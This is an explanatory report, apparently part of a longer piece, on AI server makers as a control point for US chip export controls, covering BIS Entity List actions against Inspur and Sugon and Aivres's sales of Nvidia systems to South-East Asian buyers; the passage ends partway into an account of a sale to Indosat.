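# AI server makers as a control point in the chip trade, and their sales to military-linked and state-backed buyers

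## What server integrators do and how export controls reach them

A server integrator, or server maker, buys chips and boards, builds them into complete servers or racks of servers, and sells them. Dell, Supermicro, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Lenovo and the Chinese firm Inspur sell servers under their own brands. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn build them mainly for the big cloud companies. Most advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, reach a data centre inside a server that one of these firms built.

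Since 2022 the United States has required licences to send such chips to China and a number of other countries, largely to keep them out of Chinese military hands. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. It cannot watch every chip, so officials and analysts look for places in the trade where a few companies handle most of the goods and know who is buying. Server makers seem to fit, because they take the order, know who is paying and need a delivery address. The main cases from 2019 to 2026, which concern military-linked buyers in China and state-backed buyers in South-East Asia and the Gulf, raise the question of how useful that knowledge is.

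### One chip, from designer to user

Nvidia designed the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's current best, but owns no chip factory. According to the annual report in Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026), Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung make the company's wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory; and contractors including Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products.

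A foundry, the factory that makes a chip, knows the company that designed it but has no particular reason to know who will buy the finished part. That hardly matters when the designer is Nvidia, but it can matter a great deal when the designer is obscure. Chips that TSMC made, for example, ended up with Huawei, the blacklisted Chinese technology company. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, reports that foundries had relied on designers' own statements of how powerful their chips were and had trouble catching false ones. In January 2025 BIS responded with a rule that required foundries to vet designers and collect formal attestations of chip performance.

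After the foundry and the packaging plant, our H200 goes to an assembler that mounts it on a board, typically with seven others. The assembler works to Nvidia's order and ships where Nvidia directs, so it learns little more than the name of the next company in line. Nvidia then sells the board to a server maker. According to the *Business* chapter of Nvidia's annual report, the company's direct customers include server makers, contract manufacturers, system integrators and distributors, and it sells data-centre products as racks, subsystems or modules.

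Nvidia knows more about some of its indirect customers than others. Its engineers advise cloud companies before they buy, and it estimates that some indirect customers each account for a tenth or more of its revenue, so it knows who its largest users are. Many other end customers are harder for it to identify because they buy through several layers of server makers, integrators and distributors. In its note on *Segment Information*, for example, Nvidia estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan.

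The server maker puts the board into a chassis with ordinary processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and cooling, then tests the server and ships it. To do this, it needs to know the configuration, the quantity, the name on the purchase order and the delivery address. It normally has serial numbers too, and someone will contact it when a part fails under warranty. A large order also raises questions about power and cooling at the site, which a buyer would find hard to answer if the site did not exist.

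All of this works well if the buyer runs the data centre. If the buyer is a distributor or reseller, the server maker may have little more than that company's statement about the end user, the organisation that will finally use the machine. Exporters generally cannot see whether their customer transfers the chips again, as CSIS observed, and BIS itself relies heavily on what the recipient reports. CSIS was writing about a licensing scheme that Washington has since abandoned, but resale poses the same problem without it.

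Finally, the server arrives at a data centre, whose operator may use it or rent it out. An operator that rents it out knows who holds each account and, because it meters usage for billing, how much computing each account uses. It can also cut a customer off, which nobody further up the chain can do once the goods have left. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, note that this makes rented computing seem easier to trace than physical exports. But they also cite reports that Chinese-linked customers have hidden behind intermediaries when renting. In those cases the operator, much like a server maker selling to a reseller, knows its direct customer but relies on that customer's word about who the end user is.

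### Brands and contract manufacturers

The industry calls branded makers like Dell original equipment manufacturers (OEMs) and contract manufacturers like Quanta original design manufacturers (ODMs). In practice, a branded maker sells a catalogue of machines to any buyer, often through resellers, while a contract manufacturer builds to the specification of a very large customer. The market-research firm IDC calls a contract manufacturer's direct sales to cloud companies "ODM Direct".

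Worldwide server market revenue reached a record $166.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC's latest figures (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026).

| Seller | Revenue, 2Q 2026 ($bn) | Share, 2Q 2026 | Share, 2Q 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | 22.2 | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Supermicro | 10.2 | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Lenovo | 8.4 | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| HPE | 5.9 | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| IEIT Systems (Inspur) | 4.0 | 2.4% | 4.0% |
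| ODM Direct | 89.7 | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| All others | 26.0 | 15.6% | 15.5% |

IEIT Systems is a subsidiary of Inspur (Prickett Morgan, 2026, *Have You Tried To Buy A Server Lately?*, trade press). It was the only one of the five brands whose revenue fell.

The table covers servers of every kind. Servers with graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes) brought in $87.4 billion, a little over half the total. IDC does not rank the sellers of GPU servers separately in the same release, and it does not divide ODM Direct by company. Figures for individual contractors have to come from weaker sources. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS, reporting remarks by Foxconn's chairman, puts the company's share of the AI server market at roughly 40%. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that Foxconn leads in Nvidia racks, while Inventec and Wiwynn concentrate on servers built around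 chips that cloud companies design for themselves. The categories also overlap. Foxconn assembles products for Nvidia as well as selling servers, and branded makers also hand production to Taiwanese contractors, so a server's brand does not reliably show who built it.

For export control, the split between the two kinds of seller matters more than the ranking. A brand with a worldwide reseller network is often unsure who its customer is, whereas a contract manufacturer delivering thousands of racks to Microsoft or Google has little doubt. The brands' side of the business has been growing. ODM Direct's share fell from 64.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 50.2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI boom lifts worldwide server revenue to $122.6bn* (2026), which reports IDC's figures. It recovered somewhat in the second quarter but stayed well below its level a year earlier,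 and Dell alone gained nearly as many points as the contract manufacturers lost.

Stolarski and colleagues also see demand spreading from the largest cloud companies to smaller specialist ones, ordinary businesses and government-backed programmes. Cyprus Mail reports that more than 40 countries are pursuing government-backed AI computing, and Nvidia says its sales for such national projects more than tripled in fiscal 2026, to over $30 billion. Many of these buyers are new, so server makers have less information with which to judge them.

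### The legal tools

The basic tool of export controls is a licence requirement that depends on the product and the destination. BIS defines a class of goods by technical limits, and an exporter whose product exceeds them must check whether shipping it to the destination requires a licence. For AI chips, the limits concern processing power, processing power relative to the chip's size, and how fast the chip exchanges data with memory and other chips.

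These controls have covered complete computers from the start. Nvidia dates the first restrictions on its A100 and H100 to August 2022, and they applied to any system or board containing those chips. On 7 October 2022 BIS turned this into a general regulation, with one control category for the chips and another for computers and electronic assemblies that contain them. A controlled chip therefore remains controlled when it is installed in a server, and a server maker that ships the machine abroad is itself exporting controlled goods, regardless of what Nvidia did earlier.

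In October 2023 the government extended the licence requirement beyond China to several dozen countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the goods were going. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand stayed outside the country groups, so a server maker could generally ship there without a licence if the buyer had no such parent and the seller did not know that the machines would go on to someone who needed one. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for top chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind and replace the rule. In its annual report filed in February 2026, Nvidia still described the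 scope and timing of the replacement as uncertain.

Exporters that need a licence can still sell if BIS approves their application. BIS normally refuses applications under a presumption of denial, and weighs each one under case-by-case review. Tang and Tran write that on 13 January 2026 BIS moved sales of the H200 and comparable chips to China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the new policy, total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users, and the licence holder must identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised rental over a network. The chips must also pass through a US testing laboratory, which lets the US government collect a 25% tariff. Nvidia received a licence for small amounts in February but had earned nothing from it by the time of its filing, and it did not know whether China would let the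 chips in. Six months later, Nvidia was still assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast.

BIS places organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, including Inspur, on the Entity List. A supplier then needs a licence to send them the items specified in their entry, usually everything that US export rules cover, including ordinary parts. The list has long had a gap, because a listing did not automatically cover the named organisation's separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to cover companies at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended it that November for a year.

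The foreign direct product rule is the main way US export controls reach a Taiwanese company that builds a server in Taiwan around a chip made there. It applies US controls to goods made abroad if their maker used certain American technology or software, or if the plant depends on equipment that is itself a product of such technology. Advanced foundries all use American tools, so the rule covers practically every leading AI chip. BIS used a version of it against Huawei in 2020, and in October 2022 wrote further versions for advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and supercomputers. A server shipped from Taipei to Shanghai can therefore need a US licence, as one shipped from California would.

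Officials can also carry out end-use checks, which are inspections to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. They may visit a company before they grant a licence, or after delivery to see the machines. In China they need the government's cooperation. Tang and Tran doubt that verification there can work well, because owners can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide the beneficiary, and the line between civilian and military users is often unclear. Inspectors will also only ever see a sample, since roughly half a million GPU servers are sold worldwide in a single quarter, based on IDC's revenue figure and an average price of about $170,000. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is running in, which might help inspectors choose where to look, but Tang and Tran describe it as limited, for now, to the newer Blackwell generation.

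A company may face penalties for violating export controls even if it did not know about the violation, as Nvidia warns its investors. For a criminal conviction, however, prosecutors must show that the defendant acted wilfully, so evidence of what a server maker's staff knew is very important in the cases that reach court.

### Four tests of a chokepoint

People in this field use "chokepoint" rather loosely. The term is more useful if it means a position in the trade that meets four tests: few firms occupy it, buyers could not easily get the same goods or services elsewhere, the firms can see who the buyer is, and US law can reach it. A position may pass some of these tests and do badly on others.

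Chip designers do very well on three of the criteria. Nvidia has rivals, including AMD, Huawei and the cloud companies' own design teams, but almost every server maker offers its chips, and years of software written for them make it hard to switch. It is an American company, so US law clearly reaches it. The difficulty is seeing who the buyer is. Two direct customers supplied 36% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, but supervising them may not reveal the final buyer, because a direct customer may be a manufacturer building for somebody else.

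Server makers are closer to the buyer and usually know more. The five leading brands and a handful of Taiwanese manufacturers have most of the market, but the makers that IDC groups as "all others" sold more in the quarter than Supermicro and Lenovo combined. A customer refused by one maker can often buy a similar eight-chip server from another. The newest systems, liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs, may be harder to get elsewhere. Nvidia says that only a small number of partners integrate systems for its key customers and that some may fail to keep up as designs grow more complex. The reach of US law varies by company. Dell, HPE and Supermicro are American. The Taiwanese firms come under the foreign direct product rule and need Nvidia's chips to stay in business. Inspur is Chinese, and the main way the United States can restrict it is to stop others from supplying it.

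Cloud operators have the best continuing view of the customer, since they deal with the customer for as long as the rental lasts. The biggest operators are few, but specialist ones are multiplying, and a renter can change provider far more easily than a factory can change chips. A renter can also split a job among providers or clusters. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran noted that if a customer could spread a sensitive workload over about ten clusters, any reporting threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. The same experts thought the United States could feasibly control overseas data centres by attaching conditions to chip exports. They thought it more complicated to control foreign customers' use of machines inside the United States, because nothing crosses a border. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control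 authority to cloud services, but it had not become law when Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026.

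## Inspur and Sugon: Chinese server makers listed for military supercomputing

Because Inspur is Chinese, US officials have tried to restrict it through suppliers such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia, but were slow to do so fully. BIS listed Sugon, another Chinese server maker, in 2019 and Inspur's parent company in 2023, but did not list the subsidiary that sells Inspur's servers until 2025.

### A state company with American suppliers

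Inspur began as a state-owned electronics factory and developed the first pager that could display Chinese characters. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that Shandong province now owns a majority of the company, and that the Chinese state and military turned to its servers more than a decade earlier to reduce their reliance on foreign companies. TechCentral, a South African technology site, reported in 2023 that Inspur had also benefited from a boom in data-centre construction across China.

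Inspur's own documents make the state's role in the company fairly plain, though DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, counted it among several "nominally private businesses" in 2020. In *浪潮集团有限公司重大事项信息公开*, a disclosure of major company matters, Inspur Group says that important decisions go to its Communist Party committee first. It also reports setting up a subsidiary with 300 million yuan of capital to take on "new infrastructure" work that the province assigns and to help build and run such projects. In Chinese policy, that term covers data centres and AI computing as well as mobile networks. Inspur was already running computing for officials by then. Inspur Cloud, the group's cloud business, dates its government cloud service to 2013 in its *Development History* timeline and claims first place in that market by 2015.

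None of this is military work, and provincial ownership and Party oversight are ordinary features of a Chinese state company. Inspur also had a large commercial business. DatacenterDynamics reported in 2023 that its Chinese customers included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile. It ran joint ventures in China with IBM and Cisco, and Microsoft had invested $20 million in it in 2005. Nvidia called Inspur "fantastic", and Intel was a major supplier.

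By 2021 Inspur's main listed subsidiary had annual sales of nearly $10 billion. In March 2023, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters cited IDC figures ranking the group as the world's third-largest supplier of data-centre servers. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Inspur and 27 other Chinese entities added to U.S. trade blacklist* cites Chinese analysts who said Inspur supplied more than half of the AI servers sold in China.

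This mix of customers makes Inspur hard to control through its suppliers. A processor that Intel sold to Inspur could end up in a search engine's data centre, a provincial government's cloud or a military laboratory, and Intel would see only the sale to Inspur.

### Sugon's listing in 2019

Sugon, also known as Dawning, makes servers and high-performance computers, in which thousands of processors work together on one problem. BIS placed it on the Entity List in June 2019. The rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), named Sugon as one of three organisations leading China's development of exascale computers, machines that can perform a billion billion calculations a second.

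The other two were openly military. A research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) owned the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, whose mission, according to BIS, was to support military modernisation. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had been on the list since 2015 for using American processors and boards in supercomputers that officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

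In its case against Sugon itself, BIS wrote that the company had publicly acknowledged "a variety of military end uses and end users" for its high-performance computers. Suppliers would now need a licence to send Sugon anything subject to US export rules, and BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial.

BIS also listed three companies in which Sugon had a direct or indirect stake. Sugon owned a majority of Higon, an investment and technology company. Higon owned a majority of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, better known as Hygon, which designs server processors of the x86 type that Intel and AMD make. Higon also had a substantial stake in the third company, which produced chips. BIS argued that their ownership made all three a significant risk, but it did not accuse any of them of military work. It named each one separately, which it did not do for Inspur's affiliates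 when it listed Inspur four years later.

The same 2019 rule added a name and four addresses to NUDT's entry, because BIS found that NUDT had used them to keep buying goods after 2015. The name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, is a transliteration of NUDT's Chinese name. Before the change, a supplier that searched the list for that name might have found nothing.

### The Pentagon list and the investment ban

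In June 2020, the Pentagon published a list of 20 "Communist Chinese military companies" that included Inspur and Sugon. Congress had ordered such a list two decades earlier, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *Pentagon Identifies 20 'Communist Chinese Military Companies'*. According to the law firm Wiley's *Department of Defense Releases List of Companies Tied to Chinese Military* (2020), the Pentagon had determined that the PLA owned or controlled the listed companies.

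The listing did not stop anyone from selling to Inspur. Intel briefly paused chip shipments, then resumed them because the list carried no sanctions, according to DatacenterDynamics. Intel's decision suggests that suppliers may keep selling to a major customer officially linked to the Chinese military as long as the law allows it.

The statute behind the list also authorised the president to use emergency economic powers against the named companies. Its successor, Section 1260H, does not, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). *Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Certain Companies* (Biden, 2021) banned Americans from buying or selling the publicly traded securities of companies listed in its annex. The ban took effect in August 2021 and gave existing investors until June 2022 to sell.

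The annex names Inspur Group but omits Sugon and the three publicly traded subsidiaries that Inspur Group lists in its 2022 disclosure. The order let the Treasury add companies that a named company owned or controlled, but it did not add them automatically. The ban applied to securities, so chip sales could continue.

### The parent without the subsidiaries

On 2 March 2023 BIS added Inspur Group Co., Ltd. to the Entity List. In *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), BIS gave the same one-sentence reason for listing Inspur and five other organisations, including the AI company 4Paradigm, the processor designer Loongson and a national research centre for parallel computing. It said they had acquired, or tried to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation. BIS did not mention supercomputers in connection with Inspur, although The New York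 Times and others have since linked the listing to them.

BIS again set a presumption of denial. It also gave Inspur Group a "footnote 4" designation, which applies a version of the foreign direct product rule to the company. The designation mattered because many of the chips in a server come from Taiwan. Sugon's original 2019 entry had no such footnote.

The restriction, severe on paper, applied to a holding company. Because the list did not automatically cover subsidiaries, the rest of Inspur remained outside the listing. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke says this gap has let a good deal of business with blacklisted Chinese groups continue. Intel and others had been selling to a subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, which makes the servers. BIS's entry for the parent included two aliases and one address, 1036 Langchao Road in Jinan. The same rule added thirteen aliases and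 thirteen addresses to the entry for Tianjin University, so BIS was clearly able to write a broad entry when it wanted to.

An unlisted Inspur subsidiary could still buy everything below the technical limits, including ordinary processors, memory, network cards and weaker AI chips. A server maker needs all of these, and can build most of its products from them alone. The gap did not give the subsidiary access to Nvidia's best chips, which already needed a licence for China.

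Freifeld and Nellis reported that Nvidia, AMD and other American suppliers were "scrambling" to work out whether they had to stop selling to Inspur's subsidiaries. The Commerce Department told the reporters that shipments to related companies were a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter must look into before shipping, because those companies might pass the goods to the listed parent. The warning sign was clear in this case, since Freifeld and Nellis found that an Inspur subsidiary and its parent had the same corporate address.

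A supplier could investigate, but had few ways to get an answer. Its invoice would show a sale to Inspur Electronic Information, but only people inside Inspur could see whether the parts stayed with that company or what the parent did with the finished servers. The supplier could ask for assurances or give up one of its largest customers because of a suspicion.

The New York Times found that within days of the listing, Inspur registered its main business at a building down the road, so parent and subsidiary no longer shared a registered address. A reporter who visited the building in 2026 saw no Inspur sign, and a security guard said that few people worked in the office and that Inspur was really based in the industrial park down the street. The newspaper does not establish why Inspur moved the registration, but the move made parent and subsidiary look more separate to anyone who checked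 only the paperwork.

It is uncertain how much American suppliers sold to the subsidiaries over the next two years. AMD and Nvidia executives faced questions about their dealings with Inspur, according to *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units*, a March 2025 Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Reuters could not determine then whether US companies were still doing business with the subsidiaries. Nvidia declined to comment, and AMD did not immediately reply.

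Inspur's accounts show that the 2023 listing did not cripple its server business. Inspur Electronic Information's unaudited report, *2025 年第一季度报告* (2025), gives revenue of 46.9 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2025, up 165% on a year earlier. The next listings took effect in the last week of that quarter. Net profit was only about 1% of revenue, as one would expect of a company that spends nearly everything it earns on other firms' components. The figures do not show which firms supplied them.

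### What BIS closed in March 2025

BIS acted against Inspur again on 25 March 2025, listing six subsidiaries in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025): Inspur Electronic Information Industry and two related companies in Beijing and Hong Kong, as well as Inspur (HK) Electronics, Inspur Software and Inspur Taiwan. BIS gave a more specific reason this time, writing that the six had contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for supercomputer projects of the Chinese "government and/or military".

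The new entries are much harder to evade by changing a name or an address. For Inspur Electronic Information, BIS listed eight aliases, including its newer English name, IEIT Systems, and "Wave Electronic Information Industry". Inspur's Chinese name, *Langchao*, means "wave", and BIS listed the company's street address as 1036 Langchao Road, 1036 Inspur Road and 1036 Wave Road. It also listed offices in several other cities and multiple addresses in Hong Kong.

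BIS also set a "policy of denial" for licence applications involving the subsidiaries, which on its face is even stricter than a presumption of denial.

| Organisations | Listed | Licence policy at listing | Footnote 4 at listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugon and three chip affiliates | June 2019 | Presumption of denial | No |
| Inspur Group | March 2023 | Presumption of denial | Yes |
| Six Inspur subsidiaries | March 2025 | Policy of denial | Yes |
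| Nettrix, Suma Technology, Suma-USI, Henan Dingxin | March 2025 | Policy of denial | Yes |

Before 25 March, a chip supplier could treat the sale as one to an unlisted company and weigh up a red flag. From that date it needed a licence, even for ordinary parts, and BIS had announced that it would refuse one. Goods already on their way could still arrive without a licence until 24 April.

The listings still applied only to the companies they named, so they did not cover subsidiaries that BIS left out. The most important of these was Aivres, Inspur's Silicon Valley affiliate, which kept buying Nvidia systems. Inspur's own brand has since lost share in the world server market. The 2025 listings may have contributed, but the general limits on AI chips for China would also have held it back, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the listings caused.

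### Nettrix, Suma and the suppliers behind Sugon

On the same day, nearly six years after Sugon's own listing, BIS listed four companies connected to Sugon: Nettrix, Suma Technology, Suma-USI Electronics and Henan Dingxin. BIS said they had helped develop Chinese exascale supercomputers and had given Sugon "significant manufacturing capabilities".

The addresses in the two rules show close ties between some of these companies. In 2019 BIS listed 15 Haitai Huake Street, in a Tianjin industrial zone, as one of Sugon's addresses, and in 2025 it listed Nettrix at the same street number. The two companies also had offices in the same Beijing software park, but that is weaker evidence, since many firms may share a park. In Kunshan, BIS listed Nettrix, Suma and Suma-USI at 88 Nansong Road.

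If Nettrix was already using the Tianjin site before 2025, a supplier could have matched its address, but not its name, to Sugon's entry. A match would not have barred the sale, since Nettrix was not itself listed, but it would have been a good reason to ask who would use the parts.

A shared address does not show who owns a company, and BIS did not claim that Sugon owned Nettrix. BIS based its case on what the companies did for Sugon. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* goes further, saying that the four companies supplied Sugon with hardware from Intel and Nvidia and software from Microsoft. That would make them a direct route around the 2019 listing, but BIS mentioned only manufacturing in the reasons it gave. Reuters could not immediately reach Nettrix, Suma or Suma-USI for comment.

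### How strong is the evidence of military use?

To list a company, BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. It does not have to prove this in court first. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, adds companies by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. BIS publishes its conclusions in the rule, usually in a few sentences, without the supporting documents.

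The public case against Sugon is stronger than the one against Inspur. BIS says that Sugon acknowledged having military customers, which outsiders could in principle check, although the rule does not quote Sugon's statements or say where it made them. BIS also named Sugon as one of three leaders of the national exascale programme, alongside two military institutions. This is weaker evidence than the acknowledged customers, because Sugon's machines did not necessarily do the same work as NUDT's.

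BIS has published no comparable admission for Inspur. In 2023 it gave one general reason for six organisations. Its 2025 reason was more specific but did not make clear whether the customer was the military or a civilian part of the government. Elsewhere in the 2025 rule, BIS says the subsidiaries contributed to supercomputers "for military end use", but it names no machine, laboratory or contract, so readers have to take this central claim on trust.

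The Pentagon has since given its own grounds for listing the two companies. It published an updated list of Chinese military companies in February 2026, withdrew it, and issued a nearly identical one in June. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes Inspur as indirectly affiliated with China's industry ministry and with the agency that oversees the defence industry. It also calls Inspur a contributor to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of joining civilian and military technology, because of its ties to the industry ministry and to the body that manages state-owned companies. It claims no PLA tie for Inspur, but describes Sugon as indirectly affiliated with the PLA, the industry ministry and the body that manages state-owned companies.

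These grounds are thinner than the label "Chinese military company" suggests. The same notice lists the car maker BYD and the internet company Alibaba for ties to some of the same civilian bodies, and none of its short entries includes evidence. The grounds for listing Inspur are also weaker than those Wiley described for the 2020 list, which were that the PLA owned or controlled the companies, since Shandong province owns most of Inspur. The tie to the defence-industry agency is the part of the Pentagon's case that bears most directly on military work, but the notice does not describe that tie.

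The New York Times reports as fact that the Chinese military turned to Inspur's servers, and procurement records show Chinese universities, some with ties to defence research, seeking its machines. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a competitor, has sued Inspur over alleged patent infringement and sanctions violations, according to Tom's Hardware. In its rule, BIS wrote that Inspur's subsidiaries had acquired or tried to acquire American goods. Much of that trade would have been lawful before March 2025. The rule does not contain the allegation, which Tom's Hardware attributes to BIS, that Inspur "illegally obtained" restricted hardware.

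This evidence makes it likely that some Inspur servers have gone to military users, especially since Inspur is China's largest server maker and Beijing wants to replace foreign equipment. The narrower claim, that Inspur developed supercomputers for the military, rests mostly on the US government's assertion.

Inspur told DatacenterDynamics in 2023 that it was evaluating the sanctions, but declined to comment further. It did not respond to Reuters that year, did not immediately reply to Reuters in 2025, and did not respond to The New York Times in 2026. After the 2025 listings, China's foreign ministry condemned the move and promised to protect Chinese companies. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of using military issues as "pretexts" to politicise trade and technology, Free Malaysia Today reported. Neither statement addressed whether Inspur had built supercomputers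 for the PLA.

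## Aivres and Maginfra: how Inspur's network kept buying Nvidia systems

In March 2025 BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries but not Aivres, the one in Silicon Valley, which builds servers around Nvidia's newest chips. Over about two years Aivres exported billions of dollars' worth of equipment to South-East Asia, where its customers included companies that rent computing to Chinese firms. Export-control lawyers thought at least one of these sales was lawful. Maginfra, a newer company in Inspur's home city of Jinan, has been importing expensive servers into China. If those servers contain restricted Nvidia chips and had no licence, someone has broken US law, but there is only indirect evidence of what they contain.

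### From Inspur Systems to Aivres

Aivres was for years legally named Inspur Systems, Inc., and the sign outside its Californian office read "Inspur". The New York Times found that the sign changed to "Aivres" not long after BIS listed the Chinese parent, Inspur Group, in March 2023. Jordan Nanos, who has studied the business for the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the newspaper that Aivres operated in the United States with the same servers, employees and offices as Inspur.

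The new name made no legal difference, because BIS had not listed the American subsidiary under the old one, but it may have made the link to Inspur harder to spot. A supplier's compliance officer who searched the Entity List for "Inspur" would have found the parent, while a search for "Aivres" would have found nothing. According to Data Center Dynamics' *HPE files lawsuit against Inspur alleging patent infringement and deceptive business practices*, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) accuses Inspur of removing its branding from products sold in the United States, partly to hide patent infringement and partly to keep trading there. The complaint names Aivres, along with Inspur Group, its server company IEIT Systems, and several other affiliates, including KAYTUS in Singapore. HPE competes with all of them, and its claims are allegations.

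Nvidia can sell to Aivres because the Entity List restricts exports, and a sale from one Californian company to another is not an export. When Aivres ships a finished server abroad, it has to follow the same rules as Dell or Supermicro. It also may not buy restricted goods on behalf of a listed company. Aivres could therefore lawfully sell a rack of Nvidia chips to an Indonesian telecoms company, but not pass the same rack to its parent in Jinan.

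Nvidia gives Aivres "elite" status, the highest tier in its partner programme, and Aivres has sponsored Nvidia's annual conference in San Jose. In late November 2026, two months after The New York Times published its findings, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that Nvidia's website still listed Aivres as an elite partner.

When a reporter asked about Nvidia's partners in China that had won bids to supply military-linked institutions, a Nvidia spokesperson replied that any company could join its partner network and that membership "does not mean they receive products from us", according to The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026). That is a fair point about a directory of almost 1,000 firms, but it has little bearing on Aivres, which has plainly been receiving Nvidia's products in large quantities. Of its business with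 Aivres, Nvidia told The New York Times that it sells to well-known partners who work with it to ensure that every sale complies with US export rules.

Four federal officials told the newspaper, on condition of anonymity, that the government had begun looking into Aivres, but it was unclear how far the inquiry had got. Aivres did not respond to The New York Times or CBS News.

### A one-third stake

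Aivres does not publicly disclose its ownership structure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* cites court filings that describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, formerly Inspur Electronic Information Industry. FilingReader (2025), an automated digest of company disclosures, reports that Inspur Group and its affiliates held 32.37% of IEIT in July 2025, when the group was still buying shares.

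| Company | Known owner | Stake | On the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspur Group | Shandong province | Majority | Since March 2023 |
| IEIT Systems | Inspur Group and affiliates | 32.37% (July 2025) | Since March 2025 |
| Aivres | IEIT Systems, indirectly | Not disclosed | No |

This fits the Wall Street Journal's description of Aivres's parent as one-third owned by Inspur. A third of the shares can be enough to control a company if many small investors hold the rest, and BIS evidently thinks Inspur Group does control IEIT, since its listing in the Federal Register (2025) calls IEIT a subsidiary. But a third is well short of half, the threshold BIS later chose for extending a listing to a company's affiliates.

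The Entity List also does not restrict dividends, so it does not prevent IEIT from taking its share of any profit Aivres makes on servers in Malaysia.

### $5.6 billion of exports

The New York Times and ImportGenius, a trade-data company, analysed shipment records to work out what Aivres had been selling. Reporters also examined corporate documents and supply contracts, and visited sites in China, South-East Asia and California.

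They found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology from the United States to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, or roughly $240 million a month. Computers containing Blackwell chips, together with other Nvidia equipment, made up more than $3 billion of this. The period extends eleven months beyond BIS's listing of IEIT, Aivres's parent, so the listing evidently did not put Aivres out of business.

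Two Aivres deals give an idea of how many chips $3 billion might buy. In one, Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each for about $100 million, or $3.1 million a rack. In the other, which the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026, it was to supply about 500 such racks for $2.5 billion, or $5 million a rack. At those prices, $3 billion would buy 600 to 960 racks, holding 43,000 to 69,000 chips. This estimate is rough because the $3 billion includes other equipment and Aivres may also have sold smaller servers.

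The buyers included data centres and technology firms that serve Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest internet companies. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that BIS added it to the Entity List in November 2026. Another was Aolani, the customer for the 500 racks. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025 and was expanding to give it a cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips. Aolani said it was then running about $100 million worth of hardware. The expansion was 25 times that size, and it was not clear who was paying for it. The order may overlap with the exports that The New York Times counted, so adding the two sums could count some sales twice.

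Nvidia had no objection to the Aolani deal. It told Tom's Hardware that its finance, compliance and field staff clear every cloud partner before it can receive Nvidia products "directly or through an OEM". If so, Nvidia had vetted Aolani itself and was not relying on Aivres to know who the buyer was.

Several outlets have repeated the $5.6 billion figure, but their reports don't independently confirm it. RedState's *The Nvidia Scandal Just Took Another Disturbing Turn* (2026) presents it as the result of a new analysis, while CBS News credits it to The New York Times. The finding is still fairly solid, because shipment records are good evidence of who sent what to whom. They don't show who later used the machines over a network, and IBTimes UK notes that these records don't establish that anyone moved restricted chips illegally to China.

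### Thirty-two racks in Jakarta

The smaller deal is better documented because the Wall Street Journal traced the chips from Nvidia to the final user. In mid-2024 Aivres negotiated the sale of the 32 racks to the cloud division of Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company that Qatar's Ooredoo and Hong Kong's CK Hutchison jointly own.

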